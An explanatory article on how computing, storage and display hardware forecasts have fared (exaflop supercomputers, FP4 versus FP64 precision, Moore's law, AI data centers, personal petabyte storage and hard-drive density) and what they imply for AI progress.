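# Forecasts of computing, storage and display hardware, and what they imply for AI progress

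## What do exaflop, petabyte and pixels per degree measure, and how are such trends projected?

Hardware forecasts estimate how fast, how large and how cheap computing equipment will become. Forecasters usually make them by extending a past rate of improvement, a method that dates from the 1960s, when the chip industry was only a few years old. From the 1990s on, engineers and AI researchers used it to project that within a few decades people would have exaflop computers, petabytes of personal storage and displays as sharp as the human eye can resolve. Many of them expected artificial intelligence to follow. The units in these projections can be misleading, since two machines both labeled "exaflop" can differ ten-thousandfold in the work they do for a physicist.

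### Speed and precision

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. The prefixes are the ordinary metric ones, which NIST, the US standards institute, reserves for powers of ten. Tera means 10^12, peta 10^15 and exa 10^18. An exaflop is a speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, or a billion billion operations per second.

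That figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses for each number. At 64 bits (FP64), a number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits. At 4 bits (FP4), there are only sixteen possible patterns, which in the usual version stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. AI chips make this coarse scale usable by keeping a shared scaling factor for each small block of numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains that more bits give more precision but take more storage and computation. AI developers have moved steadily toward fewer bits.

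Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, note that simulations in physics, chemistry and biology need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while machine learning works with 32 bits and increasingly with far fewer. A simulation may feed each step's result into the next millions of times, so small rounding errors can accumulate. A neural network adds up many rough contributions, and small errors in each usually don't spoil the result.

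The effect on the headline number is very large. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes these peak speeds for its Vera Rubin NVL72, a single rack holding 72 of its processors:

| Precision | Peak speed of one rack |
|---|---|
| FP4 | 2,520 petaflops (2.52 exaflops) |
| FP8 | 1,260 petaflops |
| FP16 | 288 petaflops |
| FP32 | 9.36 petaflops |
| FP64 | 2.4 petaflops |

One rack is therefore a two-and-a-half-exaflop machine for some AI work, and about a four-hundredth of an exaflop machine for a climate modeller. In the preceding model, the GB300 NVL72, the gap was wider still: NVIDIA gives 1,080 petaflops at FP4 and 0.1 petaflops at FP64, a ratio of more than 10,000. It would take ten thousand of those racks to reach an exaflop at FP64, even on paper. (Manufacturers often print a higher "sparse" figure as well, which counts operations the chip can skip because some of the numbers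 are zero. The figures here are the "dense" ones wherever NVIDIA makes the distinction.)

A chip's peak speed, or its speed "on paper", is the number of operations it can complete in each clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares this figure to a speed of light for the machine, since no program will exceed it. TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, uses a measured speed instead. Its test, Linpack, times a machine as it solves a large system of linear equations with as many equations as unknowns. The standard method takes about ⅔n³ operations for n unknowns, and the score is that count divided by the time taken. A million equations in a million unknowns need about 6.7 × 10^17 operations, so a machine sustaining an exaflop would finish in about two-thirds of a second. The table of coefficients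 alone would fill eight terabytes of memory.

TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires full 64-bit arithmetic and rules out algorithms that need fewer multiplications, methods that solve the problem roughly and then refine the answer, and software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic with whole numbers. An exaflop on Linpack, which five machines had reached by TOP500 (2026)'s June list, means that thousands of processors worked together on one problem at full precision and kept up that speed to the end. An exaflop at FP4 on a data sheet is the maximum speed of one rack doing arithmetic on numbers that can take only sixteen values. If a forecast of "exaflop computing" leaves out the precision, the date it comes true could differ by decades depending on which of these a reader has in mind.

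A second test, HPL-MxP, sits between the two. The machine does most of the work at low precision, then refines the answer in steps using 64-bit arithmetic until it reaches the accuracy required by Linpack. Dongarra and Luszczek report that Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached one exaflop this way, compared with slightly over 0.4 on ordinary Linpack. However, the score depends on the precision used in the main step. According to the reference page *HPL MxP*, going from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic in that step roughly doubles a machine's result on the same problem with the same final accuracy, and the organisers have since set 16 bits as the minimum.

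### Memory, storage, displays and cost

Arithmetic units can only work as fast as data reaches them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, in bytes per second. The Vera Rubin rack has a memory bandwidth of 1,400 terabytes per second. At its FP4 speed, it can do about 1,800 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so a program that does fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle. Memory bandwidth also limits supercomputers. On HPCG, a companion test to Linpack that relies heavily on memory, the top machine of 2026 reached 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack score.

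A count of FLOP/s can misstate how much AI a given stock of chips can run, because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold over the past year, on an index that includes both. Computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

A petabyte is a unit of storage equal to 10^15 bytes, or a thousand terabytes, enough for forty thousand films of 25 gigabytes each. Some software instead counts a petabyte as 2^50 bytes, properly called a pebibyte, which is about 13% larger. This difference is too small to matter in forecasts that span decades.

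Pixels per degree measures a display's sharpness by counting the pixels that fit in one degree of the viewer's field of view. Pixels per inch is the wrong unit for this because sharpness depends on how far away the viewer is. At distance d, one degree covers a width of about 0.0175 × d, so a phone with 300 pixels per inch, held 12 inches from the eye, gives 300 × 12 × 0.0175, or 63 pixels per degree. At six inches, the same phone gives half that. A headset that spreads 2,000 pixels across 100 degrees averages only 20 pixels per degree, even if its screen has many pixels per inch, because its lenses stretch the small screen over most of what the wearer sees.

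Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware, adjusted for inflation. A $30,000 chip that runs at a petaflop delivers about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Comparisons over time are misleading if the old chip's speed is measured in FP32 and the new chip's in FP4, because much of the apparent gain then comes from switching to a less precise number format. The switch can still benefit AI, but it doesn't help users who need the extra precision.

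Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. Because it is a total rather than a rate, it is measured in FLOP, with no "per second". A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 116 days on a machine sustaining one exaflop. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time someone runs it. Each version of a model is trained once, but total inference compute grows with every user and every question.

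### Moore's law

The best-known hardware trend began as an argument about cost. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects become common enough to raise the cost again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected the rate to hold for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He based the projection on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

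It held anyway, and in the follow-up, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly ways of wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. The first two could continue, but cleverness could add perhaps only another factor of four, so Moore forecast that doubling would slow to every two years by the end of the decade. Few later extrapolations have been so careful. A smooth curve can be the product of several separate improvements, and its slope changes when one of them stops.

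Intel's *Press Kit* now describes Moore's law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Neither this version nor Moore's original describes how fast a computer runs. According to an obituary in Fortune (2023), the popular version, in which performance doubles every 18 months, came from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who allowed for better transistors as well as more of them. Tom Halfhill, in Microprocessor Report (2004), writes instead that people simply took the midpoint between 12 and 24 months. "I never said 18 months", Moore told an interviewer in 1997, in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*.

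Halfhill complained that by 2004 people were applying Moore's law to clock speeds, disk capacity, network bandwidth and even the fortunes of a software company. Some of these grew exponentially for long stretches, but each for its own reasons and at its own rate. Moore predicted in 1965 that a component would cost a tenth as much by 1970, but cheaper transistors make computation cheaper only if designers find a use for the extra transistors, and they make computers cheaper only if designers don't spend the saving on bigger machines.

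Moore told the same interviewer that Moore's law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to keep pace with it to compete and spent whatever that took. The trend therefore depended on continued spending as well as on physics.

### Projecting a trend

Almost every long-range hardware forecast rests on one formula:

future value = present value × 2^(years ÷ doubling time)

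The doubling time sits in the exponent, so modest disagreements about it become enormous over a couple of decades.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | about 1,000,000 times |
| 18 months | 13.3 | about 10,000 times |
| 24 months | 10 | about 1,000 times |

Halfhill tested different doubling times against real chips. Starting from Moore's 50 components in 1965, a 12-month doubling time predicts 27.4 trillion transistors on a chip in 2004, an 18-month one 3.3 billion and a 24-month one 37 million. Intel's processors that year had between 125 million and 592 million, which implies a doubling time of 20 to 22 months. The popular 18-month figure was only a few months too short, but it overestimated the transistor count of even the largest of those chips more than fivefold.

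When hardware improves exponentially, a large error in a forecast quantity can correspond to a modest error in the date. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, which is ten years at a 12-month doubling time and twenty at 24 months. A speed forecast for a given year can therefore be a thousand times too high, yet computers may reach that speed a decade or two later. Whether such a forecast counts as a failure depends on what people planned to use it for.

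The formula also works only if the doubling time stays constant. Halfhill passes on a half-serious amendment from a colleague, Dave Epstein, which starts with a doubling time of 12 months in 1970 and adds six months every decade. Applied in ten-year steps, this gives growth of about 100,000 times by 1990, compared with about a million times if the doubling time stays at 12 months. The two forecasts are identical until 1980, so data up to that year could not have shown which was better.

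Finally, a projection depends on which quantity is doubling. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, the quarterly total would grow roughly a hundred-million-fold in twenty years. But the total rises both when chips get faster and when customers buy more of them, and spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. The sales trend therefore doesn't show that the computing power of one chip, or the amount a dollar buys, doubles every nine months.

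### Three claims in one forecast

A sentence such as "by 2030 we will have exaflop computers, and so intelligent machines" predicts that the hardware will exist, that ordinary people will own it, and that it will lead to intelligent machines. A benchmark result or a data sheet can confirm the first prediction. The second depends on price, electricity and whether anyone wants such a computer at home. Moore hedged on ownership in 1965, when he predicted "home computers" and then added "or at least terminals connected to a central computer". People who use a chatbot on a phone, for example, use a great deal of computing power but own almost none of it.

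The remaining claim is that better hardware will make AI more capable. Supporting it requires evidence about AI systems, such as how their results change as training compute grows while the methods stay the same. A faster supercomputer is not enough evidence. China's LineShine, which tops the 2026 ranking, leads at 64-bit arithmetic, but Tom's Hardware points out that it is not among the world's leading machines for training AI. The claim about capability can also be true when the claim about ownership is false, since a few companies could own the computers and rent time on them to everyone else.

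Capability here means what a system has shown it can do on a task, such as the share of a set of mathematics problems it solves. Whether the system also understands what the problems mean is disputed, and a higher score does not settle the question.

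## Have forecasts of exaflop computing come true?

Forecasts of exaflop supercomputers have come true, though several years later than the US government wanted. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed an exaflop at 64-bit precision in 2022, and the largest AI data center now has a peak of about 1,500 exaflops at 16 bits. A good desktop computer would still need to be about 600 times faster to reach an exaflop, even at 4 bits.

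### The forecasts

Bell and Gray (1997) forecast the next fifty years of computing in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*. Gordon Bell had run research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment, and Jim Gray was a leading database researcher. They reported that processor speed, storage capacity and network speed were all growing by about 60% a year, or a hundredfold each decade. At that rate, computers in 2047 would be ten billion times more powerful than those of 1997.

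The gain they called "safe" to predict was much smaller, at least 100,000 times. A footnote gives their reasoning. The chip industry's own roadmap projected 450 times as many transistors on a chip by 2010, so reaching 100,000 would take a further factor of 225 over the remaining 37 years, or growth of only 16% a year. Over the whole half-century, the cautious forecast requires growth of 1.26 times a year, a doubling every three years. The two forecasts are 100,000 times apart, so the outcome is very likely to fall between them, and the rate of 1.6 times a year is a better test.

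Bell also reviewed his own forecasts. In 1975 he had predicted that a time-shared computer with eight megabytes of memory, then priced at $1,000,000, would sell for $8,000 in 1997. This forecast, which implied that prices would fall by about 20% a year, came true. He did not foresee that mass production would push prices even lower, or that people would buy a hundred million personal computers a year. He concluded that his hardware forecasts had mostly been too conservative, while his software forecasts, such as those for speech recognition, had been too optimistic.

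The 1997 chapter fits this pattern only in part. Its timetable has speech-controlled computers arriving in 2001, ten years before Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones. But some of its hardware figures were also too high. Bell and Gray repeated the industry's expectation of eight-gigabyte memory chips by 2010. The densest chips on sale that year held about half a gigabyte.

The US defense research agency DARPA instead started with a machine it wanted. In 2007 it asked the computer architect Peter Kogge to form a study group. Kogge recalled in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that the group was asked what technologies engineers would need by 2015 to build an exaflop computer. That allowed about half the time the previous thousandfold advance had taken. The other conditions were 500 racks and 20 megawatts of power (Kogge 2009, slides). An exaflop in 20 megawatts is 50 gigaflops per watt. The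 group distinguished "exascale" from "exaflops" because it wanted a thousandfold gain at every size, with a single rack reaching a petaflop and a small embedded computer a teraflop.

In September 2008, the group reported that existing trends were "insufficient" to reach exascale within five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. Electricity was the main obstacle. The group's hypothetical design, using technology it expected to exist by 2015, would have drawn close to 70 megawatts.

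Official dates then slipped. According to the white paper *Exascale Research* (2011), the US energy department was aiming for an exascale machine in 2018, still at 20 megawatts. *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, put the date for the national effort at around 2020.

In 2008 the manufacturer Fujitsu Siemens predicted that the power of a desktop PC would grow a million-fold in 25 years, which means doubling every 15 months. ITPro's *PC power to increase a million-fold* quotes the company's strategist Dave Pritchard, who expected the ordinary PC of 2033 to run at "the equivalent of three petahertz", with at least 100,000 cores, a petabyte of memory and half an exabyte of storage. He also expected this growth to lead to AI, and compared the moment when computers "start to think for themselves" to the discovery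 of fire.

### Supercomputers

Frontier entered the TOP500 ranking in mid-2022 with 1.102 exaflops on the 64-bit Linpack test. It drew about 21 megawatts, so it achieved 52 gigaflops per watt, slightly better than DARPA's target. This was seven years after the 2015 date that DARPA had chosen. The study group had doubted that date from the start, and it correctly judged that existing trends would not produce an exaflop machine by 2018.

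If lower-precision arithmetic counts, the energy department reached an exaflop in 2018, the year it had named. That year researchers ran a genomics program at 1.88 exaflops on Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, doing much of the arithmetic in 16 bits.

Bell and Gray's growth rate of 1.6 times a year was fairly accurate. The fastest machine of June 1997, Intel's ASCI Red, ran at just over one teraflop on Linpack, and growth at that rate would reach an exaflop in the autumn of 2026, four years after Frontier did. Bell and Gray also correctly expected "massive computing power" to come from enlarging clusters of ordinary computers, the largest of which contained hundreds of machines in 1997. LineShine, the current leader, has 13.8 million cores on about 45,000 processors, so much of the growth since 1997 came from buying more processors. A forecast of the speed of a single chip or a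 home computer cannot include growth from that source.

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists five machines above an exaflop, and the November ranking left them in the same order:

| Machine | Country | Linpack speed (exaflops, FP64) |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 |
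| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 |

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, or about 19 megawatts per exaflop, compared with about 16 for El Capitan. LineShine lacks the graphics-type processors that the other machines rely on, which makes it slower than them at lower precision. It reaches 7.92 exaflops on the mixed-precision test HPL-MxP, compared with 16.7 for El Capitan, 11.6 for Aurora and 11.4 for Frontier.

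The supercomputer speed record has grown much more slowly since 2022. It rose from a petaflop in 2008 to an exaflop in 2022, doubling about every 17 months, but the next doubling took four years. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) found the ten leading systems unchanged and only 27 new entries among the 500, the fewest ever "by a wide margin". The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). At Bell and Gray's rate, it would have risen by about 26%.

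The ranking is incomplete because owners choose whether to run Linpack and submit the result. LineShine appeared unexpectedly in June, and few AI companies enter their largest machines. When the list changes little, it shows that scientific supercomputing has slowed, or at least the part that owners report, but not that the world has stopped building large computers.

### AI data centers

Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of new entries to AI data centers, which are absorbing the new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its capacity at 1.5 million "H100-equivalents", meaning that it could do as much arithmetic as 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H100 AI chips,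 which were introduced in 2022.

Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents amount to about 1,500 exaflops (1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s) at 16 bits. In August, when the site was smaller, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave the site's capacity as both 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second at 8 bits, which works out to 1.98 petaflops per H100. The chip runs half as fast at 16 bits, or 0.99 petaflops, and multiplying that by 1.5 million gives the total.

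One building site in Memphis has a peak 16-bit speed about 75 times the combined measured 64-bit speed of the whole TOP500. When both are compared at 64 bits, the TOP500 is faster. By August, SpaceXAI had installed about 110,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors at the site and at least 330,000 of the newer GB300s. A rack of 72 GB300s provides 0.1 petaflops at 64 bits, so 330,000 GB300s would reach less than half an exaflop, about a fifth of LineShine's speed. The older GB200s, a quarter of the chips on the site, would supply most of its 64-bit arithmetic.

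When NVIDIA began selling that rack, the GB300 NVL72, in 2025, a customer could buy an exaflop in a single cabinet, though only at FP4. For 64-bit arithmetic, which a physics simulation might use, the rack's theoretical peak speed is about that of the world's fastest supercomputer at the start of 2005. NVIDIA designed the chip this way because circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up space that AI customers, who place the largest orders, would rather have for low-precision arithmetic.

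They also have far more money. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August, while a government supercomputer such as El Capitan costs hundreds of millions. The chips and other computing equipment in Colossus 2 had a power capacity of 946 megawatts, 22 times what LineShine draws and 47 times the 20 megawatts that DARPA allowed its engineers for an exaflop in 2007. AI companies set themselves no such limit and have built bigger machines. The forecasts above projected how much computing would fit into a given machine or budget, and none anticipated that for AI the budget itself would grow fastest.

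### When would a personal exaflop arrive?

A powerful desktop PC does most of its arithmetic on its graphics card. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999. NVIDIA rates its peak speed at 1.68 petaflops at FP4 and 0.42 at FP16, again without the "sparse" doubling. At FP64 it reaches about 0.0016 petaflops, because NVIDIA puts very few 64-bit circuits in its gaming cards.

These speeds allow a rough date for a personal exaflop. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023 (a later section examines where that figure comes from). If desktop cards improve at the same rate and buyers keep spending the same amount, adjusted for inflation, then

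years = ln(10^18 ÷ current speed) ÷ ln(1.49)

At FP4, the card currently runs at 1.68 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so it has to become about 600 times faster to reach an exaflop. If speed grows by a factor of 1.49 per year, that would take about 16 years (ln 600 / ln 1.49 ≈ 6.4 / 0.40).

| Precision | Speed now (petaflops) | Increase needed | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 1.68 | 600 times | 16 | about 2043 |
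| FP16 | 0.42 | 2,400 times | 20 | about 2046 |
| FP64 | 0.0016 | 610,000 times | 33 | about 2060 |

The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. At Bell and Gray's 1.6 times a year, the FP4 exaflop would arrive in 14 years, and at their cautious 1.26 it would take 28. The rate of 1.49 rests on only three years of data, in which price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. That rate also describes the hardware data centers buy. Gaming cards might improve more slowly, particularly while chip makers can earn more by serving AI companies.

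The FP64 row is the least believable because it assumes that 64-bit speed on desktop cards will grow as fast as AI performance. Games and AI models don't need 64-bit speed, so card makers have little reason to increase it that quickly. A 64-bit exaflop at home may take much longer than 33 years.

The formula doesn't include power. The RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, and an exaflop card that drew the same amount would have to do 600 times as much work per joule. Whether chips can improve that much depends on physical limits, which are discussed later. Every tenfold increase in the budget brings the date forward by about six years, and a buyer could in principle buy 600 cards today. They would cost about $1.2 million at the launch price and draw some 340 kilowatts, as much as a few hundred homes use on average. Even then, they would fall short of an exaflop in practice, because they would spend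 much of their time waiting for data from one another.

Desktop computing is either well ahead of Bell and Gray's 1997 trend line or more than a hundred times behind it, depending on the precision used. Intel built ASCI Red from Pentium Pro processors, which it also sold for desktop computers, and each had a 64-bit peak of 200 megaflops. Applied to a 1997 PC, the trend line's ten-billion-fold gain would give two exaflops in 2047, passing one exaflop a year or two earlier. On that trend, a desktop should be about a million times faster by the end of 2026. The RTX 5090 is 8 million times faster than the Pentium Pro at FP4, about 500,000 times faster at FP32 and only 8,000 times faster at FP64. A strict comparison uses 64 bits throughout, as the Pentium Pro figure does, and on that basis even the "safe" gain of 100,000 times is still some way off. For running AI models, the low-precision figures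 are the relevant ones.

The Fujitsu Siemens forecast is doing worse. A doubling every 15 months from 2008 would have made PCs about 20,000 times more powerful by now. A top graphics card of 2008, NVIDIA's GTX 280, reached 0.93 teraflops at FP32, and the RTX 5090 reaches about 105, a gain of about 110 times. Using the RTX 5090's FP4 speed instead raises the gain to 1,800 times, less than a tenth of the forecast gain. The prediction about core counts may be the closest to coming true. NVIDIA advertises 21,760 "cores" on the RTX 5090, but these are simple arithmetic units. Pritchard was presumably thinking of full processor cores, of which a desktop PC has a couple of dozen at most.

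### Does it matter who owns the computer?

Bell and Gray said that time-sharing, in which many people used one machine, had mattered "when computers were very expensive". By 1997, they wrote, people shared a computer only if it held information they all wanted. AI has brought time-sharing back for the original reason, since the machines that run the best models cost far more than any user could pay. Even AI companies rent computers, and Anthropic and the maker of the coding tool Cursor both use SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

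Sharing a computer is cheaper than owning one for most people because they need a lot of computing for only a short time. By Epoch AI's August estimate, Colossus 2 cost about $32 million per 16-bit exaflop. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about 20 cents per second for an exaflop, before electricity, staff and profit. At that rate, someone who needed an exaflop for one minute a day would pay $12 a day for the hardware. If they owned an exaflop machine instead, it would be idle more than 99.9% of the time. By 2043, if the calculation above is right, owning one might cost only $2,000 in today's money, but rented computing should have become cheaper too, so sharing would still cost less.

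Who owns the hardware makes little difference to how capable AI becomes, but it affects what people can do without permission. The owner of a data center can raise prices, turn customers away or keep records of what they ask. A model on a desktop card works without a network connection, and no company can withdraw it. At present, such models have to be fairly small, because the RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory. An exaflop desktop card would be of limited use for running larger models unless its memory grew along with its speed.

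## Why do people not own a petabyte of storage?

In 2004 Rodney Brooks, who then ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, noted that a $400 iPod had gone from 10 to 20 gigabytes in a year. His article *The Other Exponentials* (MIT Technology Review, 2004) projected that if this doubling continued every year, people would have 20 petabytes in their pockets in twenty years, and a teenager could probably carry every film ever made. The arithmetic is right, since twenty doublings turn 20 gigabytes into about 21 petabytes.

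The trend held for about three years. In 2007 Apple sold a 160-gigabyte iPod for $349, exactly three doublings from Brooks's starting point. When Apple stopped selling the hard-drive iPod in 2014, the largest version still held 160 gigabytes, while capacity on Brooks's trend would have reached 20 terabytes. Phones, which replaced the iPod, use flash memory, a type of chip that keeps data without power. Apple's first 2-terabyte iPhone went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, and 2 terabytes is still about the most built-in storage a phone has. That is a hundred times the capacity of the 2004 iPod, an average of one doubling about every three years, but a ten-thousandth of the forecast.

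Moore had at least started from five data points. Brooks extrapolated a single doubling for two decades.

### What people wanted a petabyte for

A petabyte is far more than anyone needs for documents and music. The forecasters who wanted that much were thinking of video, and in particular of recording a whole life. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray estimated how much storage this would take:

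| What a person records | Per day | In a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Everything they read, with a few pictures | 2–10 megabytes | 60–300 gigabytes |
| Everything they hear people say, as text | 0.5 megabytes | 15 gigabytes |
| The same speech, as compressed sound | 40 megabytes | 1.2 terabytes |
| Everything they see, as compressed video | 20 gigabytes | 1 petabyte |

The first three rows correspond to about eighty years of recording. At 20 gigabytes a day, eighty years of video would take only 0.6 petabytes, so Bell and Gray seem to have rounded up considerably.

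In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, Gray (1999) set the research goal of building a "personal Memex" that would record everything a person saw and heard and retrieve any of it on request. He named it after a desk that the engineer Vannevar Bush had imagined in 1945, which would hold all of its owner's books and records. Gray thought a personal Memex was already feasible for text and sound. Good-quality video would need 80 terabytes a year, or 8 petabytes in a lifetime, and high-definition stereo images might need ten times more. He expected this to become affordable in a few decades.

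Bell tried the idea on himself at Microsoft. *CyberAll* (Bell, 2000) reported that all the media in his personal and professional life took up 16 gigabytes, which cost $160 to store on disk. The project grew into MyLifeBits, a database that also captured the web pages he visited, his phone calls and his messages. *MyLifeBits* (Gemmell, Bell and Lueder, 2006) reported that the database held 245,371 items in 107.6 gigabytes by November 2005. Video files made up 1,303 of the items but more than half of the bytes. Everything else was growing by about half a gigabyte a month, so a terabyte would last a lifetime even at twice that rate.

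The forecasts for text and sound therefore came true quickly. In *Challenges in using lifetime personal information stores*, Bell, Gemmell and Lueder (2004) expected personal computers to have terabyte drives within five years, and Hitachi began selling one in 2007. Video needed much more storage. When the MyLifeBits team recorded television programs they might want to watch later, they soon had nearly 2 terabytes.

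The experiment also showed that it is easier to store a record of a life than to use it. Gemmell and colleagues found that Bell could not remember much of what the collection contained, so he would never search for it. Labeling items by hand made the user do clerical work. One of the most successful features was a screen saver that showed old photos and video clips at random, because the family had almost never watched the videos before.

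### Why drives stopped improving so quickly

A hard drive stores each bit as a magnetized patch on a spinning platter. The number of bits per square inch, called areal density, largely determines how much a drive holds. It also affects the price per bit, since a denser platter costs little more to make. IBM's first disk drive, in the 1950s, stored about a thousand bits per square inch, and in 1996 the company shipped a product that stored a billion. When Bell and Gray wrote, density was growing as fast as processor speed, by a factor of 1.6 a year.

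Growth in density then slowed sharply. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026), a survey by two IBM engineers, puts it at 8.5% a year between 2012 and 2025, which only slightly more than doubles density in a decade. The cost per terabyte fell faster, by 13% a year, because manufacturers also saved money in other ways, such as by fitting more platters into each drive. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest drives grew from 10 to 20 terabytes between 2016 and 2021, while density stayed near 1.1 trillion bits per square inch for several years. Adding platters can't make up for slow density growth for long, because they all have to fit in a standard-sized case.

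The density of hard drives could not have kept growing at the old rate of 1.6 times a year. From IBM's billion bits per square inch in 1996, it would have reached about 830 trillion in 2025. Each bit would then have occupied less than one square nanometer, a patch about three atoms across. The densest drive sold in 2025 had 2.13 trillion bits per square inch.

Hard drives run into a problem well before bits shrink to a few atoms. A platter's magnetic coating consists of tiny grains, and each bit needs several of them to give a clear signal, so smaller bits need smaller grains. But if a grain is too small, ordinary heat can flip its magnetization and erase the data. Engineers can use a material that holds its magnetization more firmly, such as an alloy of iron and platinum, but then the drive's write head is too weak to change that magnetization.

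Heat-assisted recording solves this by using a laser to heat a spot on the platter for an instant. The heat makes the material easy to magnetize, and the bit becomes stable again as the spot cools. Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate, saw the need for this method early. In a set of slides, Kryder (2006) predicted that the existing method would reach its limit at 0.5 to 1 trillion bits per square inch, close to where density later stalled. He still projected growth of 40% a year because he assumed that new methods would arrive in time.

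*After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) used the same rate to project that a laptop-sized drive with two platters would store about 40 terabytes and cost about $40 in 2020. The largest such drives on sale that year held 2 terabytes. The paper's main purpose was to compare hard drives with thirteen possible replacements, and this part was more accurate. It concluded that any solid-state technology would struggle to match hard drives on cost per terabyte, and none has matched them. According to *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), Kryder and Kim also expected flash to reach its technical limits before 2020. Flash makers avoided this by stacking memory cells in layers.

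Other forecasters made the same mistake about hard drives. The Register's *HDD data density to hit 2.4Tb/in² 'by 2014'* (2009) reported a forecast by a Hitachi executive, and AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reported one by an industry consortium. In *The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems*, Rosenthal (2016) reproduced a 2008 Seagate roadmap that showed heat-assisted drives arriving in 2009, and noted that Seagate was now planning to ship them in 2017.

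| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Seagate: heat-assisted drives in 2009 | Large-scale production from 2024–25 |
| 2009 | Hitachi: 2.4 trillion bits per square inch by 2014 | 2.13 trillion in 2025 |
| 2009 | Kryder and Kim: 40-terabyte two-platter laptop drive in 2020 | 2 terabytes |
| 2014 | Industry consortium: 100-terabyte drives by 2025 | 36 terabytes |
| 2021 | Seagate: 50-terabyte drives in 2026 | 44 terabytes |

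The main difficulty was making heat-assisted drives that lasted. Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* lists three problems that delayed Seagate between 2020 and 2023: the tiny part that focuses the laser's energy was unreliable, the platters had to survive repeated heating, and too many drives came off the production line faulty. Seagate had to develop a second generation of the technology before it could manufacture in volume.

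The latest delay is a year or two on a technology already in production, which is more encouraging than the fifteen-year wait for the first product. Seagate had planned to reach 50 terabytes in 2026 and 100 in 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *Seagate*). In March 2026, it announced that it was shipping 44-terabyte drives in volume to two large cloud companies (Seagate, 2026). Customers are due to start testing the 50-terabyte model in late 2027, with sales to follow in 2028, and Seagate now plans drives of 80 terabytes or more for 2031. Western Digital and Toshiba, the only other remaining manufacturers, are also moving to heat-assisted recording. Rosenthal (2026), in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, thinks density growth could now speed up significantly, but warns that Seagate may take longer than it projects.

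### What a petabyte costs

In 1999 Gray expected storage to become a hundred times cheaper within ten years, a fall of 37% a year. The table compares that rate with actual prices, starting from the $10,000 per terabyte that Bell paid in 2000. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* gives the 2009 price, about $100 for a typical 500-gigabyte drive. The later prices come from Kretzschmar, who runs a home server and kept eight years of receipts for external drives (*Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, 2026).

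| Year | Price per terabyte | Price at Gray's rate | Actual cost of a petabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 2009 | $200 | $160 | $200,000 |
| 2018 | $18.00 | $2.50 | $18,000 |
| 2020 | $14.58 | $1.00 | $14,600 |
| 2023 | $11.11 | $0.25 | $11,100 |
| 2026 | $27.50 | $0.06 | $27,500 |

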